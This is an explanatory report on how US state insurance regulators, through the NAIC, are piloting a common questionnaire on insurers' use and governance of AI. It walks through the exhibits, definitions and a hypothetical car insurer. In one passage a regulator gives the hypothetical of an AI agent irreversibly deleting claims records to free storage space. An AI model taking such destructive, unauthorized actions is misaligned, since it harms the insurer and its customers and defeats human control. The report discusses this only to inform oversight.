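# The NAIC's twelve-state test of a common way to examine insurers' use of AI

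## How US states regulate insurers and their use of AI

In August 2026 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) reported that twelve US states were testing a common questionnaire on how insurers use and control artificial intelligence. The states had begun in March. Some asked insurers the questions during examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate inquiry, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

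The body named in that title (the Working Group), chaired by Wisconsin's insurance commissioner, Nathan Houdek, drafts the questionnaire. The questionnaire was called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool until the summer of 2026 and is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (the Supplement). According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), the Working Group changed the name to reduce confusion about the document's purpose, since it is not a certification program, a rating system or a new insurance law. Its potential effect depends on who regulates insurance in the United States and what powers they have.

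### State regulators and the NAIC

The states do most of the regulating of insurers, a role Congress left to them in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Each state has an insurance department whose head, usually called the commissioner, licenses insurers and enforces the state's insurance code. A company that sells car insurance in thirty states therefore answers to thirty departments, though the department in the state where it is legally based takes the lead on overseeing its finances.

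These officials coordinate through the NAIC, a group for the top insurance regulators of the states, the District of Columbia and the US territories (ThinkAdvisor, *NAIC Adopts Artificial Intelligence Principles*, 2020). Its members hold public power in their own jurisdictions, but the association itself cannot license, fine or examine anyone. Its staff defend state-based regulation in Washington. In *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*, Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) oppose proposals in Congress for a moratorium on state AI rules, arguing that it would displace working insurance law and leave gaps. This is a lobbying paper, and its claim that states already supervise AI in "a highly coordinated and consistent manner" is somewhat at odds with the need for a pilot to find common questions.

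NAIC documents affect insurers in different ways. A model law is a draft statute that binds insurers in a state only after the state's legislature enacts it. A bulletin is a notice from the commissioner to the state's insurers explaining how the department interprets existing law. It doesn't need legislative approval, and the NAIC may supply the template. Examiners use a handbook to plan and carry out reviews, and it affects insurers only through the questions examiners ask them.

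When the NAIC adopted its template bulletin on AI in 2023, Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's commissioner, reminded colleagues that it was an interpretive bulletin that each state would consider for itself, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. The Supplement is closer to a handbook. The Working Group took up a draft of it on August 31, 2026, which is in the meeting materials of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). In that draft, the exhibits are optional, and the existing handbooks on market regulation, financial examination and financial analysis remain authoritative. A regulator who sends the questions should cite the state's examination authority or another legal power to do so.

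### What examiners can demand, and under which laws

In a market conduct examination, a department reviews how an insurer treats consumers: how it advertises and sells, whom it accepts, what it charges and how it settles claims. The department can act without a complaint, starting with an analysis of market data and then moving to a targeted examination of, for example, how a company handled homeowners' claims after a storm. Examiners can demand claim files, underwriting guidelines and rating manuals, and compare what the company did with what its policies and the statutes required.

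In a financial examination, examiners assess whether the insurer will be able to pay claims. They review its accounts, its reserves for future claims, its investments and the controls around all of these, and they can ask for board papers and internal audit reports as well as ledgers. Between examinations, the department's financial analysts follow the company's filings. Insurers also file an annual disclosure on their corporate governance. Larger insurers also file an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, in which they describe the risks they face and the capital they hold against them.

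A single AI tool can concern both sorts of examiner. At the August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, gave the example of a claims tool that makes errors. The errors begin as an operational problem, but they become a regulatory problem if they lead the insurer to treat consumers inconsistently, and a financial problem if they affect payments or reserves.

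Most of the law that examiners apply is older than insurers' use of AI. State acts based on the NAIC's model on unfair trade practices prohibit unfair or deceptive conduct in insurance. Acts on claims settlement set standards for how insurers investigate and decide claims, and typically forbid them to refuse payment without a reasonable investigation. An insurer that let software reject claims in bulk might find it hard to show that it had met this requirement. Rating laws for property and casualty insurance (roughly, cover for cars, homes and liability) require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Inadequate rates are too low to cover future claims, so these laws protect insurers' solvency as well as consumers.

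The word "unfairly" is necessary in that phrase because insurers routinely discriminate between customers by risk. A rating plan, for example, is meant to charge a driver with three accidents more than a driver with none. Unfair discrimination means treating people differently on a prohibited ground, such as race, or treating people differently when they present the same risk. ThinkAdvisor reported in 2020 that regulators and consumer representatives at the NAIC feared companies could use AI to hide illegal discrimination.

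None of these laws has an exception for software. According to Sonnichsen and colleagues, regulators hold that the same duties apply whether a person, an algorithm or an outside vendor made the decision.

### Where insurers use AI

The Working Group began surveying insurers in 2021, one line of business at a time. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 88% of 193 auto insurers, 70% of 194 home insurers, 58% of 161 life insurers and 92% of 93 health insurers used AI or machine learning models, or planned to use or explore them. These combined figures don't show how many companies were already using models. The auto, home and life reports also date from 2022 and 2023, so they are a poor guide to what those insurers use today.

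They are more useful for showing how insurers use AI. In marketing, insurers use it to choose who sees an online advertisement. In underwriting, where insurers decide whether to insure someone and on what terms, a life insurer may use a model to assign an applicant to a risk class. Pricing models score risk and help set how much a factor such as a driver's age should change the premium. In claims, software estimates the cost of a repair from photographs of the damaged car. A fraud model might flag a claim that does not fit the usual pattern and send it to an investigator. Health insurers also use AI in prior authorization, where a plan decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. A system could approve a routine scan immediately and send a less common request to a clinician.

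Outside vendors developed roughly half of the marketing models, while auto and home insurers mostly built their own pricing and underwriting models. When an examiner asks how a vendor's model works, the insurer may not be able to explain it fully.

At the August meeting, Imsirovic gave working definitions of the technologies behind these uses. Predictive AI uses data to score, rank, classify or flag things, usually to support a decision inside a well-defined process. Generative AI creates new content, such as a summary of a claim file, and its output can sound confident when it is wrong. Agentic AI works through a series of steps toward a goal. It can use tools, update a system or route work, so it may change things directly where earlier systems only advised a person. Regulators and insurers disagree about whether generalized linear models, the standard statistical models behind many premiums,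 count as AI.

Each kind of AI raises different questions for an examiner. For a predictive model, the familiar questions are whether the company tested it, whether it is fair and whether its performance has changed. Generative AI also raises questions about whether staff can trust the output, where sensitive information goes and what happens when a vendor updates the underlying model. For an agent, the examiner also needs to know what it has permission to do and whether anyone can stop or reverse an action. Gennady Stolyarov, a Working Group member from Nevada, contrasted a chatbot that misinforms a customer, a mistake an employee can correct, with an agent that irreversibly deletes the company's claims records to free storage space.

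Imsirovic warned against ranking AI systems' risk by their labels. Predictive AI is not inherently safer, and an agent that can only make narrow policy amendments may need less oversight than one that pays claims. He would instead consider how important the decision is, how much the system can do on its own, whether the company can explain its results, how quickly it can change, and how much the insurer depends on a third party. Most of the agentic systems he had come across were early pilots in low-stakes work such as answering common questions. He formed that impression from talking to companies, and AM Best has no formal process for collecting such data.

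Regulators also distinguish an AI system from an AI model. The system is the whole machine-based arrangement whose outputs influence decisions, and the model is the component that has learned from data. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in computing budget improved models' performance on simulated cyberattacks by 59% with no retraining. An insurer could likewise keep the same model and change its risk by giving it better tools or wider permissions, so an insurance department that is satisfied with a model can't assume the whole system is acceptable.

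### The 2020 principles and the Model Bulletin

The NAIC's first common position on insurers' use of AI was a set of principles, which the Working Group developed and the full membership adopted in 2020. They call for fair and ethical use of AI, accountability, compliance with state law, transparency, and systems that are safe, secure and robust. The principles are so broad that they give an examiner little to check a company against.

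The Model Bulletin, which the NAIC (2023) adopted on December 4, 2023, is more concrete. It centers on the AIS Program, a written program for the responsible use of AI systems that make or support decisions in regulated insurance practices. In a state that issues the bulletin, the department expects every insurer authorized to do business there to have one.

Senior managers who answer to the board or one of its committees should be responsible for the program. It should cover governance, risk controls and internal audit, and follow each system from design through validation and use to retirement, in every part of the business from product development to fraud detection. The insurer should keep an inventory of its predictive models and document how it developed them. It should check its data for quality, origin and bias, and retest models as necessary, since performance can decay when live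 data drift away from the training data. It should also notify consumers when it uses an AI system that affects them. For vendors' systems, the insurer should carry out due diligence and, "where appropriate and available," include audit rights and a duty to cooperate with regulators in the contract. It may base the program on an outside framework, such as the AI risk framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

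Each insurer largely decides how extensive its program is, because controls should be proportionate to its own assessment of the risk to consumers. That assessment covers the nature of the decision, the severity of possible harm, the role of humans in the final decision, how well the insurer can explain the outcome to the person affected, and its reliance on third parties. The bulletin encourages testing for bias and unfair discrimination but does not set a method or threshold. The program is meant to reduce the risk of an "adverse consumer outcome," which the bulletin defines as a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates standards the department already enforces, so a steep but lawful premium increase does not count.

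The rest of the bulletin tells insurers what a department may request in an investigation or market conduct action, whether or not the company has a written AIS Program. The department can ask for the program itself, evidence that the company follows it, and inventories of the models and systems that could lead to adverse outcomes. When examining a particular model, it can ask what data went into the model and where the data came from, which measurements and thresholds the company applied, and what validation and drift testing found. If a vendor was involved, the department can also ask for the contract, the due diligence and any audits. It may request anything else it considers relevant. The bulletin states that its goal is not to prescribe specific practices or documentation, and it allows insurers to demonstrate compliance with the law by other means.

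### Which states have issued it

By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had issued the bulletin, according to the NAIC's adoption map (2026). Mississippi issued it on July 22, bringing the total to 25 states and the District. The map lists four other states, California, Colorado, New York and Texas, as having their own insurance-specific rules or guidance. Higher figures probably include those four. For instance, in an NAIC announcement about its health insurance survey, Commissioner Humphreys put the number of states with the bulletin at "nearly 30".

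The states that have issued the bulletin also don't all use the same text. The Mississippi Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2026) cites Mississippi's own statutes on trade practices, governance disclosure, rates and market conduct, and keeps the guidelines for the AIS Program almost word for word. It omits the template's paragraph on claims-settlement law and the stated aim of preventing unfair claims settlement practices. The omission would make little difference to an insurer with one AIS Program for the whole country, but an examiner looking into automated claim denials in Mississippi would have fewer statutes to cite from the bulletin.

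Colorado instead regulates insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources, under legislation passed in 2021. Scott Kosnoff, a partner at the law firm Faegre Drinker, explained in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot* that the state's rules focus more on the data insurers use than on AI itself. Of the twelve states in the pilot, eight had issued the bulletin by the date of the NAIC's map. California and Colorado had their own rules, and Florida and Louisiana were not listed as having either. The pilot states therefore started with different written expectations or, in those last two cases, with only general insurance law.

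States have also continued to ask more of insurers. In November 2026, California's insurance department was seeking information from insurers about their use of AI and planning a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Rodriguez (2026) reported on December 4, in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, that Connecticut, which issued the bulletin in 2024 and is also in the pilot, has proposed such testing along with mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions.

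### The missing questions

The bulletin names types of documents but doesn't give examiners a common set of questions to ask insurers. Each department in a state that has issued it must still decide which documents to request, in what form and about which models, and how much use of AI justifies a closer look. Examiners in two states could therefore send the same insurer quite different requests based on the same bulletin, and receive answers that nobody could compare. In March 2026, more than two years after the bulletin was adopted, the Working Group was still hearing a presentation from Dorothy Andrews of the NAIC on possible ways to put it into practice, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

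The bulletin also contains little about solvency. It deals mainly with harm to consumers, and none of the statutes it cites as authority covers financial examinations, although a model that sets reserves or manages investments could weaken an insurer without customers noticing. The committee above the Working Group has since charged it with creating tools to help regulators identify and assess both financial and consumer risks from AI, and the Working Group produced the Supplement in response.

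## What the questionnaire asks insurers

The Supplement gives examiners the common set of questions that the Model Bulletin lacks. Version 5.0, the draft that the Working Group took up on August 31, 2026, consists of four questionnaires and a list of definitions. An insurer counts its AI systems and models by business area in Exhibit A, describes its AIS Program in Exhibit B, gives details of individual high-risk models in Exhibit C, and lists the data used in its models in Exhibit D. PYMNTS reported a schedule that allowed for two more versions before adoption, so later versions may word some questions differently.

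### Its legal standing

The Supplement is not a law, a rating or a certification, so it has no passing mark and the examiner does not give the company a score. The chief executive of a company that sells AI to insurers called an earlier version "a preview, not a pass-fail test" in Coverager.

The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* also creates no new duty to have an AIS Program. One question in Exhibit B is whether the company has adopted a written program, but the instructions state that such questions are not meant to create new requirements. An insurer in a state that has not issued the Model Bulletin could answer "no" without breaching anything in the Supplement. However, regulators are supposed to use the responses to identify an insurer's risks and plan the rest of the examination, so a company with no program might face more questions or a longer visit.

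The regulator should cite both its legal authority for the request and the statutes that protect the answers from disclosure. Insurers care about this because a full response could show competitors how a pricing model works. The NAIC offers only the confidentiality that the requesting state's law provides. *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, advises insurers not to assume that protection is automatic, to find out which law governs confidentiality before producing anything, and to mark every document they send.

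### How an examiner uses the exhibits

The NAIC suggests that regulators start with Exhibit A and use the answers to decide whether they need the other three exhibits. If the company uses little AI, or uses it only where the inherent risk is low, the examiner can stop there. The instructions give the example of a targeted examination of claims practices. If Exhibit A shows that the company's AI has no bearing on the claims under review, the examiner can stop using the Supplement and finish with the ordinary market regulation handbook.

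Insurers in the pilot often received several parts at once instead of in this sequence because the states were testing the whole document, according to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the latest changes. The staff expect that companies may receive more limited requests in practice.

Every exhibit includes an instruction for the examiner to customize it when the examination has a limited scope, so someone reviewing homeowners' claims could delete the rows on marketing and investments. The examiner can also set a dollar threshold below which the company need not report a financial effect, and can cut Exhibit D to the types of data that matter for one line of business. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, commenting on an earlier version in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*, noted that these adjustable templates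 leave the regulator much discretion. States in the pilot may also add their own questions, according to Commissioner Houdek's remarks in the August meeting minutes published by the NAIC (2026).

The Supplement contains no criteria for choosing which insurers should receive it. The NAIC left those criteria to the existing handbooks so that examiners wouldn't have two sets of guidance that might conflict.

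Two provisions should save insurers some repeated work. An insurer that already keeps an inventory of its AI systems may suggest submitting it in place of Exhibit A. An insurer that has already given the same information to any state's insurance department can point to the earlier answer, which the regulator may accept if it is still current. The regulator can refuse in either case.

### Exhibit A: how much AI the company uses

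The first part of Exhibit A is a grid with thirteen rows, one for each business area. Seven rows cover marketing, premium quotes and discounts, underwriting, ratemaking, claims, customer service, and fraud. Another covers health insurers' decisions about whether a treatment is necessary, and one covers catastrophe triage. Three concern the company's own finances, namely investments, reserves, and reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves). The last row is for anything else that could materially affect consumers or the company's finances. Eversheds Sutherland saw the inclusion of insurers' finances as a clear expansion from the Model Bulletin.

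For each row, the insurer gives the number of AI systems it uses now and the number it introduced over a recent period, set in months by the regulator. It then counts its models in six columns. Three are for models with direct consumer impact, divided into GLMs, generative or agentic models, and other AI or machine learning models. The other three use the same division for models with material financial impact. In the final column, the insurer describes what it uses the systems for.

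The numbers in a row need not add up, because the early columns count systems and the later ones count models. One claims system may contain four models, and a model that affects both consumers and the company's finances belongs in two columns. The instructions do not specify whether to count a model once or twice if it serves two business areas. If a regulator added up the columns to compare companies, the differences could easily come from how each company counted.

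The questionnaire separates models by type to help the regulator decide what to ask next. According to NAIC staff, an examiner may be able to limit further questions if a company uses only one type of model, for example if it reports a dozen GLMs and nothing else. The separate columns also let an examiner who does not regard GLMs as AI set them aside without removing them from the form.

However, the questionnaire puts generative and agentic models in the same column, so the count would not distinguish a tool that drafts letters from an agent that pays claims on its own. The examiner would have to learn the difference from the description of uses or from Exhibit B, where the company explains how it assesses a system's autonomy and whether its actions can be reversed.

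Counts alone are a poor measure of risk, since a company with a single model that prices every policy may have more at stake than one with thirty models that sort e-mail. The second part of Exhibit A provides some of the missing information through three requests for documents. The company explains how it calculated its materiality threshold, if it used its own, documents how it assesses the risks of its AI systems, and supplies an inventory of its models in the business areas that the regulator specifies.

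For every model in that inventory, the regulator asks for the name, how the company uses the model, the wider task it belongs to and the business area. The company also gives the model's inherent risk level, consumer impact and financial impact. According to the staff summary, the new version states outright some of these requests that earlier drafts only implied. The inventory is the most important of them. It may well be the most useful page for an examiner, because it shows individual models and the company's own assessment of each.

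### The definitions that decide what an insurer reports

Whether a model appears in the consumer columns depends first on its role in a decision, which the NAIC classifies as automating, augmenting or supporting. A system automates a decision when no person intervenes, as when a program rejects an application without review. It augments a decision when it suggests an answer or advises the person who decides, such as by recommending that an underwriter reject the application. It supports a decision when it provides information without suggesting what to do, such as by retrieving the applicant's driving record.

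Only the first two roles can produce direct consumer impact. The NAIC applies the term to an AI system that automates or augments human decision-making and whose output could create a final outcome for a consumer. Examples include eligibility for coverage, premiums, ratemaking, and the denial or settlement of claims. A system still meets this definition if a human signs off on its output, so insurers cannot greatly reduce what they report just by adding a sign-off.

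The definition has "less applicability" to internal analytics, model monitoring and back-office tools that do not determine or materially affect an outcome for a specific consumer. This wording does not fully exclude such tools, and it is hard to reconcile with the company instructions for Exhibit A, under which any model that automates or augments "decision-making related to consumers" has direct consumer impact. For example, a model that assigns claims to adjusters makes a decision related to a consumer but does not settle the claim. Insurers could reasonably differ on whether to count it under the instructions or leave it out under the definition.

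A material financial impact is one above the dollar amount that would change an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. The NAIC takes this concept of materiality from the handbook for financial examiners. Either the regulator sets the amount or the company uses its own and discloses it. A large national insurer will normally have a much higher threshold than a small mutual company, so a model that is immaterial at the large insurer could be material at the small one. A threshold that varies by company makes sense in a solvency review, which examines whether a loss would endanger the company.

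A materiality threshold makes less sense for harm to consumers. Wrongly denying two hundred claims of $3,000 each would cost policyholders $600,000, which might not be material to a large insurer's accounts. The column headings for direct consumer impact contain no materiality test, so a model that made those denials should still appear there. But the form has a single space for a materiality threshold, and the staff summary describes this as the company's own threshold for deciding what to include in its responses to Exhibit A. An examiner who wants every consumer-facing model counted, however small the sums, should say so in the request.

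Regulators want companies to report inherent risk, which is the risk before accounting for any controls, and not just residual risk, which is what remains afterward. Suppose a model denies claims without human involvement and a supervisor later checks one in twenty. The checking may reduce the residual risk, but the inherent risk does not change. If companies reported only residual risk, an examiner would see a list of models that the companies believed were under control, and would have trouble finding the ones whose controls most needed testing.

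The formal definition of inherent risk, also modeled on the financial examiners' handbook, is narrower than this use of the term. It covers the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting and doesn't mention consumers. Under that definition, a model that unfairly turned away a few hundred applicants could have a low inherent risk, since the company would lose little money by refusing them. The NAIC clearly uses the term more broadly elsewhere in the draft. In the checklist for Exhibit B, for instance, inherent risks include the possibility that the company engages in unfair trade practices. An examiner reading a model inventory should therefore find out which meaning the company used when it rated a model's inherent risk "low."

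### Exhibit B: how the company governs its AI

Exhibit B comes in two forms, a narrative and a checklist. In the narrative, the insurer submits its AIS Program and answers open-ended questions about it. It explains who maintains the program, how often the board receives reports, and how it judges whether the program and the individual models are working. Larger insurers also explain how they account for AI in their Own Risk and Solvency Assessment.

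The insurer then discusses the AI systems that matter most, including any that affect its financial statements or its assessment of its own risks and controls. For systems that directly affect consumers, it should cover whether a person is involved in the decisions, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, and how the company finds and resolves errors. It should also disclose any staff reductions that came with the system. An examiner can use these answers to check one another. If a company reports that an adjuster reviews every proposed payment, but also that it processes thousands a day and has just cut half its adjusters, the reviews are probably brief.

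The insurer also states whether the people who validate the systems it built itself are independent of those who developed them. For vendors' systems, it describes the testing it carried out and explains how it makes models' workings clear when they recommend or make decisions. The questions also cover outside firms that use AI while working for the insurer, such as actuaries, auditors, claims handlers and managing general agents, which underwrite policies on an insurer's behalf. This matters because a contractor could use AI to decide customers' claims even if the insurer owns no claims software.

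The checklist is mainly a guide to the company's documents. It begins with questions about when the company adopted a written program and what part the board or management played, then lists sixteen topics, including compliance with law, data privacy, suitability for the intended use, employee training, consumer complaints, consumer notices and the oversight of vendors. For each topic, the insurer names the document that covers it and gives the page number, or explains its practice if the AIS Program does not cover the topic. NAIC staff added the page references so regulators could match a company's answers to the documents it provided. An insurer may submit only the relevant sections of a long document.

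The two forms overlap but are not interchangeable. Only the checklist covers complaints, consumer notices and employee training, while only the narrative covers independent validation, staff reductions and whether a system's actions can be reversed. Unless the company volunteered the information, an examiner would learn little from the narrative about how customers find out that AI affected them, or from the checklist about autonomous agents. Sending both forms would solve this but create more work for the company.

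Market conduct and financial examiners may both want the same policies, so the NAIC asks them to coordinate their access. Otherwise an insurer might have to explain its AIS Program to the same department twice.

### Exhibit C: the high-risk models

Exhibit C covers individual models already in production, so an experiment that has not reached customers or the accounts would not appear. The NAIC gives the example of models whose automated decisions could cause an adverse consumer outcome or have a material impact on consumers, finances or financial reporting. It does not define a material impact on consumers. The insurer sets its own risk criteria and should consider materiality, among other factors, when setting them.

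For each model, the insurer answers fifteen items. The first several cover the model's name and version, purpose, type, and the date the insurer put it into use. The insurer then states whether it developed the model itself, bought it or had a vendor build it, and whether it can modify the model when necessary. If an insurer cannot change a vendor's model, its only quick remedy for a fault may be to stop using the model.

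The next items concern risk. The company gives the model's risk class, describes how the model could harm consumers, and sets out the model's limitations, such as kinds of data absent from its training data. It also states whether the model automates, augments or supports decisions. It then explains how it tested the model's outputs, for example for accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination, how it validated the model before use, and how it monitors performance now. The company gives the date of the last test separately, so if it describes continuous monitoring but last tested the model two years ago, it would have to disclose both.

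In the remaining items, the insurer explains how the model affects its financial statements and how it reviews the model for compliance with laws such as those on unfair trade practices and claims settlement. To the extent the law permits, it also discloses any action taken against it over the model, from an informal agreement to a fine or an order to stop.

A weakness of letting insurers set the criteria is that two companies could rate the same claims model differently. One might rate it high, and the other moderate because an adjuster approves each payment. Strictly, the second company would have confused inherent with residual risk, because the adjuster's approval is a control. An examiner can discover such errors by comparing the model inventory with the company's account of its risk assessment, both of which come from the second part of Exhibit A. The examiner also seems free to pick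 a model the company does not consider high-risk, since the insurer fills in Exhibit C for the models the regulator requests, and the suggested answers for risk class include "moderate" and "low". An examiner who asked only for the high-risk models and accepted the list would depend entirely on the company's judgment.

### Exhibit D: the data

The last exhibit lists 25 types of data in alphabetical order, from aerial imagery to weather, with a final row for non-traditional data that the regulator specifies. Insurance customers would expect some of these, such as driving behavior, past losses, vehicle details, and hazards like fire and hail. Others are more sensitive, including income, education, criminal convictions unrelated to driving, personal financial information, medical data, social media, voice analysis, and the recognition or analysis of faces and bodies. One row covers accommodations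 or policy modifications that a person requested or received, which could reveal a disability.

For each type of data it uses, the insurer describes how the model uses the data and states whether it came from inside the company or from a third party, which the insurer names. The insurer completes a separate form for each line of business. If the answers are too general, the regulator may ask for a data dictionary, which defines each variable. "Geo-demographics," for instance, could mean population density or the racial makeup of a ZIP code.

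The layout limits what an examiner can learn from the form alone. Age, gender and ethnicity or race share one row, although using a driver's age to price car insurance raises quite different legal questions from using race. The company would have to separate them in its description. An earlier draft had a column for naming the relevant models beside each type of data. NAIC staff removed it to avoid repetition, so the insurer now lists the models once, at the top of the form. If a company lists five models there, the examiner may have to ask which one uses credit information.

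Another difficulty is that insurers are instructed to fill in a row only if the data was used to train or test a model during its development. This works for a pricing model that the insurer trained on its own records, but poorly for a language model bought from a vendor. The insurer may never have seen the text the vendor trained it on, and the sensitive data enters later, when staff use the model on a customer's file.

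### A car insurer fills in the form

A hypothetical car insurer illustrates how these rules work together. It has three AI systems, each with one model. The first is a generalized linear model that helps set premiums. The second is an image model that estimates repair costs from photographs of damaged cars, and an adjuster accepts or changes each estimate. The third is a language model that summarizes claim files for adjusters.

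The table shows where each one would go in Exhibit A.

| Model | Row | Part in the decision | Consumer-impact column | Financial-impact column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing GLM | Ratemaking | Automates, if software applies its results to each quote | GLMs | GLMs |
| Repair-cost image model | Claims | Augments | Other AI/ML models | Other AI/ML models, if material |
| Claim-file summarizer | Claims | Supports, unless it suggests an answer | None, or generative/agentic models | Generative/agentic models, if material |

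In the columns for systems, the insurer would enter 1 in the ratemaking row and 2 in the claims row. If the regulator asked about the past twelve months and the insurer had introduced the image model and the summarizer in that time, it would also enter 2 in the claims row for recent additions.

#### The pricing model

The GLM is the easiest to classify because the NAIC lists ratemaking and premiums among its examples of direct consumer impact. A typical pricing GLM starts from a base rate and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic of the driver. Suppose the base is 0.05 claims a year, and the factors are 1.6 for drivers under 25 and 1.2 for drivers living in a dense city. A young city driver's expected claims are then 0.05 × 1.6 × 1.2, or 0.096 a year. At an average of $5,000 a claim, that driver would cost the insurer $480 a year in expected claims, against $250 for the base driver.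 The multiplication comes from the link function in the NAIC's definition. With a logarithmic link, the model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, which is the same as multiplying them on the ordinary one.

These factors feed into every premium the company charges, so the model would almost certainly pass a materiality threshold as well. The insurer would enter it in both GLM columns.

An examiner's follow-up would probably focus on the factors. The insurer would have to disclose its use of age and location in Exhibit D, and might also list driving behavior, vehicle data and insurance scores there. The examiner could ask for the data dictionary to see how the insurer defined a "dense city," and use Exhibit C to ask how it tested the resulting prices for unfair discrimination. If the insurer had already explained the same model to another state's department, it could offer that explanation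 instead.

#### The repair-cost model

The image model goes in the claims row because the NAIC lists image analysis as an example of claims work. It produces a cost estimate and no new content, so it belongs with other AI and machine learning models. Although the adjuster makes the final decision, the model has direct consumer impact because it suggests an answer and the settlement is a final outcome for the customer.

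Its financial impact is harder to judge. Suppose the model proposes costs for 40,000 repairs a year at an average of $4,000, or $160 million in total, and the company's materiality threshold is $5 million. The payments the model influences are far above the threshold. But if the company thinks the model's estimates could be wrong by 3% overall, the error would be $4.8 million, just below it. The draft does not specify which of these amounts to compare with the threshold. An examiner who wanted to know which one the company used would need to read its explanation of its materiality calculation, which is the first item in the second part of Exhibit A.

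In a follow-up, a financial examiner might ask whether low estimates were causing the company to set aside too little for claims, while a market conduct examiner would be more interested in whether customers received enough to repair their cars. Exhibit C would show the model's limitations, such as damage beneath the bodywork that a photograph cannot capture, and how the company tested the estimates, perhaps against final repair bills. The narrative in Exhibit B would show how the company finds and corrects errors. Neither exhibit contains a question about how often adjusters change the proposed amount, but a state could add one. If adjusters almost never changed it, the company would struggle to argue that the model merely advises them.

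#### The summarizer

The language model is the borderline case. Suppose it reads the police report, the photo captions and the witness statements, and writes a one-page chronology. This gives the adjuster information without suggesting a decision, so under the NAIC's definitions the model supports the adjuster and has no direct consumer impact. The company would count it among its AI systems in the claims row and mention it in the description of uses, but could leave all the consumer-impact columns empty.

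Now suppose the company changes the model's instruction so that each summary ends with a sentence on whether the policy appears to cover the loss. Because the model now suggests an answer, it augments the decision, and the company should count it as a generative model with direct consumer impact, even though nobody has replaced or retrained it. If the insurer had drawn up its inventory before the claims department made this change, its answer would have been accurate then but would now be wrong.

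Even the plain summary can affect the result. If it leaves out a witness who saw the other driver run a red light, an adjuster who relies on it may blame the policyholder. The NAIC's allowance for back-office tools covers only those that do not determine or materially affect a specific consumer's outcome, and such an omission could materially affect it. The wording on back-office tools therefore favors counting the summarizer, while the definition of support favors leaving it out. Much would depend on how heavily adjusters rely on the summaries. The tool is a convenience if they read the whole file anyway, but adjusters with ten minutes for each claim may read only the summary.

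This problem is probably not rare. According to the NAIC's minutes of the August meeting, Imsirovic of AM Best said that claim summaries are one of the uses insurers describe to him. He said such tools only assist a person, but their output matters enough to need meaningful review, and he would want to know whether the reviewer has the information, time and authority to question the result. The company could settle the matter by asking the regulator in writing, as the instructions to Exhibit A allow. A cautious insurer would probably count the model and explain its doubts in the description of uses.

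An examiner who looked only at the model counts could miss the summarizer. The clue would be in the claims row, where the company had reported two systems but only one model with an impact on consumers. The natural follow-up is to request the model inventory, in which the insurer must describe each model's impact on consumers, and then a few summaries with the files they came from. Exhibit D might help less. Injury claims contain medical records, but if the insurer had bought the model ready-made and never tested it on such records, the instructions, read literally, would let it leave the medical row blank.

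## How the twelve-state pilot has run

The insurers in the pilot worked mainly from a version of the questionnaire earlier than 5.0. The states started with version 4.0 in March 2026 and planned to finish by the end of September, but version 5.0 didn't reach the Working Group until August 31. By then the regulators had spent about a year on the questionnaire and were still settling basic definitions while companies were filling it in.

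### The drafts before the pilot

The Working Group proposed a first version of the questionnaire in the summer of 2025, around the time of the NAIC's national meeting in Minneapolis. On September 29, the members discussed next steps for the questionnaire and for a model law on AI, according to an NAIC meeting summary. They also heard about a model act proposed by the National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers.

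Commissioner Doug Ommen of Iowa introduced version 2.0 on November 19. Minutes published by the NAIC (2025) record a plan to discuss each exhibit in detail at the Fall National Meeting and then produce a third version, which the NAIC hoped to pilot in early 2026. The NAIC's minutes for the Working Group's parent committee show that the group also asked for marked-up edits by December 2, which gave insurers and consumer groups thirteen days, including Thanksgiving, to respond.

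The Fall National Meeting opened in Hollywood, Florida, on Sunday, December 7, with a four-hour session of the Working Group. In *Wrapping Up the Year at the Fall NAIC Meeting*, Dzurec wrote for the American Academy of Actuaries that members went through the comments line by line, editing as they went, but made no definitive decisions. Carlton Fields reported in *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup* that they worked mostly on the document's background, intent and scope and on Exhibit A, so the other three exhibits probably got less time than Ommen had planned.

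Much of the work on Exhibit B came afterward. Staff notes in the margin of the redlined draft in the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) identify the sources of many edits. Some edits narrowed the questions. For example, staff limited questions about vendors to "material" AI systems at the suggestion of insurers' groups and Missouri's regulators, and removed a reference to indirect effects after the December discussion. Staff made other insertions for Wayne Turner, a consumer advocate at the National Health Law Program. The question about how a company assesses a system's autonomy and whether its actions can be reversed is marked as a suggested addition, and it remains in version 5.0.

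The Working Group held calls on February 9 and 17, 2026. Members used the second to respond to industry comments, Hilton (2026) reported in *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*. Commissioner Houdek told them that the document was a draft and that the Working Group was still taking edits, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). The pilot began less than two weeks later.

Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues (2026), in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, report that the pilot began on March 2 and list the changes in version 4.0. The drafters clarified that the questionnaire creates no new requirements for how companies assess AI governance risk, and simplified the language on direct and indirect impact. They also restored a reference to unfair trade practices in the questions on model testing and added the row on accommodations and policy modifications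 to Exhibit D.

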